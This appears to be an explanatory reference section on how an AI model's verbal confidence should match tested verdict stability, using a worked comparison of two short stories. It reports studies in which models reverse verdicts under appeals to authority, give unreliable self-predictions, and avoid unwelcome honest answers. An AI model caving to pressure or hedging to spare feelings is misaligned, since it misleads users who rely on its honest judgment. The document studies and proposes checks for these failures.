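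A model might still use hedges in its own consistent way, with "perhaps" always marking the same level of confidence even if people would read it differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions by calculating the average confidence behind each phrase. The averages were close together. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, they typically varied by only 8% of their mean within a set of questions. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one set to another, but much of that similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. With the unhedged sentences left out, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So a writer can probably learn little about an assistant's confidence from its own choice between "I think" and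 "I lean toward".

A numerical confidence rating doesn't reliably show that a verdict is stable. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), judges always put their confidence between 70 and 100, yet an appeal to authority reversed 74% of their verdicts. The reasons given for the reversed verdicts usually had little overlap with the original ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent prompts moved the confidence of 4–9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

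The newest results are better for at least one leading model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked judges to compare two answers and give a verdict with a probability, then reversed the order of the answers. GPT-6 Astra changed 23 verdicts, and its confidence had been below 0.9 in every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro had given a confidence of 0.9 or more for 52% of the verdicts it changed. High confidence from GPT-6 Astra was therefore a useful sign that its verdict would stay the same after the swap. But most of these comparisons had an answer that a careful reader could check. When Li and colleagues had three other judges look for invented claims in general replies, with no source to check against, each was right only 54–56% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 to 0.96.

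A model's internal activity can contain information about how firm a verdict is that its answer doesn't convey. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small judges to predict which verdicts would change after a swap. For Qwen3 8B, the classifier ranked a verdict that would change above one that wouldn't 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the best combination of signals from the model's output. This method requires access to the model's internals.

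Asking the assistant to predict its own behaviour ("How often would you choose S?") cannot replace counting its actual choices. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on nine evaluations of behaviour, such as giving way to pushback. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of earlier work, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same task. The two are compatible, since Blandfort and Pawar also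 found that such training improves predictions of the behaviour it covers, though it changes that behaviour and the improvement doesn't extend widely to other behaviour.

The more promising approach is to measure how much a model's answers agree before choosing how certain to sound. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) samples 20 answers to a question, finds the most common one and rewrites it to sound as certain as the agreement warrants. The certainty expressed in the rewritten answers matched the models' confidence and accuracy better than that in the originals.

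### Choosing the words from the test results

The table below is this reference's own proposal. Its thresholds are untested, and others would be defensible. It applies only to an assistant that has passed a basic control, such as choosing a complete story over a copy with the last page missing, regardless of which is shown first. Half the runs should use each order, and the prompts should not mention the author or the verdict the user hopes for.

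| What the tests found | What the assistant may say |
|---|---|
| One work wins at least 95% of runs. It leads in both orders, under every wording and under any author label. The verdict survives unsound objections and can change after sound ones. | "I think S is better" |
| One work wins at least 60% of runs, the 95% interval excludes an even split, and the same work leads in both orders and under every wording. | "I lean toward S" |
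| Different works win under different stated criteria, and each of those verdicts meets one of the two standards above. | "It depends on what you value", followed by the criteria and the winner under each |
| Anything else, including position lock. | "I have no settled view" |

Any reasons the assistant gives must also be true of the text. If 95% of runs give the same verdict, two fresh conversations would disagree just under 10% of the time. Requiring perfect agreement would hold assistants to a standard that human critics don't meet. The 60% minimum is needed because, with enough runs, even a 51% share would rule out an even split, and "I lean toward S" would overstate so slight a preference.

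One consistency test can't replace another. In Huang and colleagues' study of moral stories, the correlation between how much a model varied on repetition and how much it varied between ways of answering was only 0.25. *Jagged Judges* found that disagreement among its nine models was the best predictor of whether a verdict would later change under pressure. The strength of the models' majority had an average absolute correlation of 0.59 with later changes, compared with 0.42 for one model's consistency on repetition. A writer who can't run all the tests might therefore learn more from asking several different assistants than from asking the same one again, although different assistants can have the same tastes and make the same mistakes.

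Twenty runs in each order are too few for the middle standard. If an assistant really chose S 65% of the time in both orders, S would still tie or trail in at least one order in about 23% of tests. With 50 runs in each order, that falls to about 4%.

A quicker way to screen whether the assistant may say "I think" is to run the comparison five times in each order and see whether all ten verdicts agree. At the rates the writer observed, her assistant would choose S in all ten runs less than 1% of the time. An assistant that chose S in 95% of runs in either order would do so 60% of the time.

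An assistant in an ordinary chat has run none of these tests and can't see other conversations. The application around it could run them and add the results to the context. Without those results, the assistant should present its answer as a single reading, for instance by saying "On this reading I prefer S, but I might choose differently if you asked again."

### The answer for S and T

S won 62.5% of 80 runs across the writer's two wordings, and the interval narrowly excluded an even split, so S meets the numerical standard for a lean.

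The verdict doesn't meet the standard for order, because under the original wording S fell behind when T came first. S also lost most of its runs when the writer said that an AI wrote S. That alone would rule out "I think", but it wouldn't rule out a lean, because the writer can leave the author out. She hasn't yet tried planting a contradiction or raising objections, and neither test could make up for the failure on order.

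The assistant should therefore say that it has no settled view. If the application gave it the results, a good answer would be:

> I have no settled view on which story is better. In 40 comparisons, S won 17 of 20 when it came first and 9 of 20 when it came second, so the order mattered more than any preference between the stories. S has the more restrained ending, and T has jokes. If you tell me what the magazine usually publishes, I can compare how well each story fits.

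The writer can check the remarks about the ending and the jokes for herself, and the last sentence could lead her to ask a narrower question that may have a more consistent answer. If she asked separately which story was funnier and which had the better ending, and each question had a stable winner, the assistant could say that the choice depends on what she values.

More runs could also change the answer. Nine wins in 20 are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 26% to 66%, so S may turn out to lead in both orders. The assistant could then say that it leans toward S.

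### A verdict that passes

Now suppose the writer compares S with U, an early draft of the same story in which a character who dies on page three answers the telephone on page seven. The assistant chooses S in 97 of 100 runs, which cover both orders of presentation and several wordings of the question, and S leads in every condition. Telling the assistant that an AI wrote S lowers S's share to 92%. When the writer wrongly objects that S contains a contradiction, the assistant keeps its verdict. When she corrects the telephone scene in U and asks again, S's share drops to 70%.

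The last result matters most because it links the verdict to something in the text, which is also the reason the assistant gives. The assistant may say "I think S is better, because in the draft a dead man answers the telephone." The writer may disagree about how much that matters, perhaps because she is writing a ghost story. If she explains this, the assistant should reconsider, because it changes what the scene means.

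### The cost of hedging everything

A cautious company might have its assistant say "I have no settled view" about every work. The assistant would then never overstate an opinion, but it would give the same answer about S and U as about S and T, and the writer might never hear about the telephone. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* counts unnecessary hedges as a fault for this reason, along with missing hedges.

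The usual measure doesn't penalise blanket hedging enough. Suppose an assistant words every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5. Averaged evenly over confidence levels from 0 to 1, the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence is 0.25, so it scores 0.75. That is higher than the 0.5 to 0.7 of the best current models, even though its wording carries no information about its confidence. A developer who trained an assistant to raise this score could end up with one that sounded equally unsure of everything. The score should be used with a second measure that checks whether the assistant words firm and shaky verdicts differently.

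Hedging can also be a way to avoid giving bad news. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models they tested tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 rating points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. The study measured only which questions the models chose to answer, but an assistant with the same tendency could easily tell a hopeful writer that it all depends on taste. That is why the table allows "It depends on what you value" only when the assistant names the criteria and has a stable verdict under each.

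A developer can check for evasion by mixing pairs that have an obvious winner, like S and U, with close ones, like S and T. In some pairs, the user should say she is proud of the weaker work. If the assistant claims to have no settled view more often on these pairs than on the same pairs without the remark, it is sparing her feelings.
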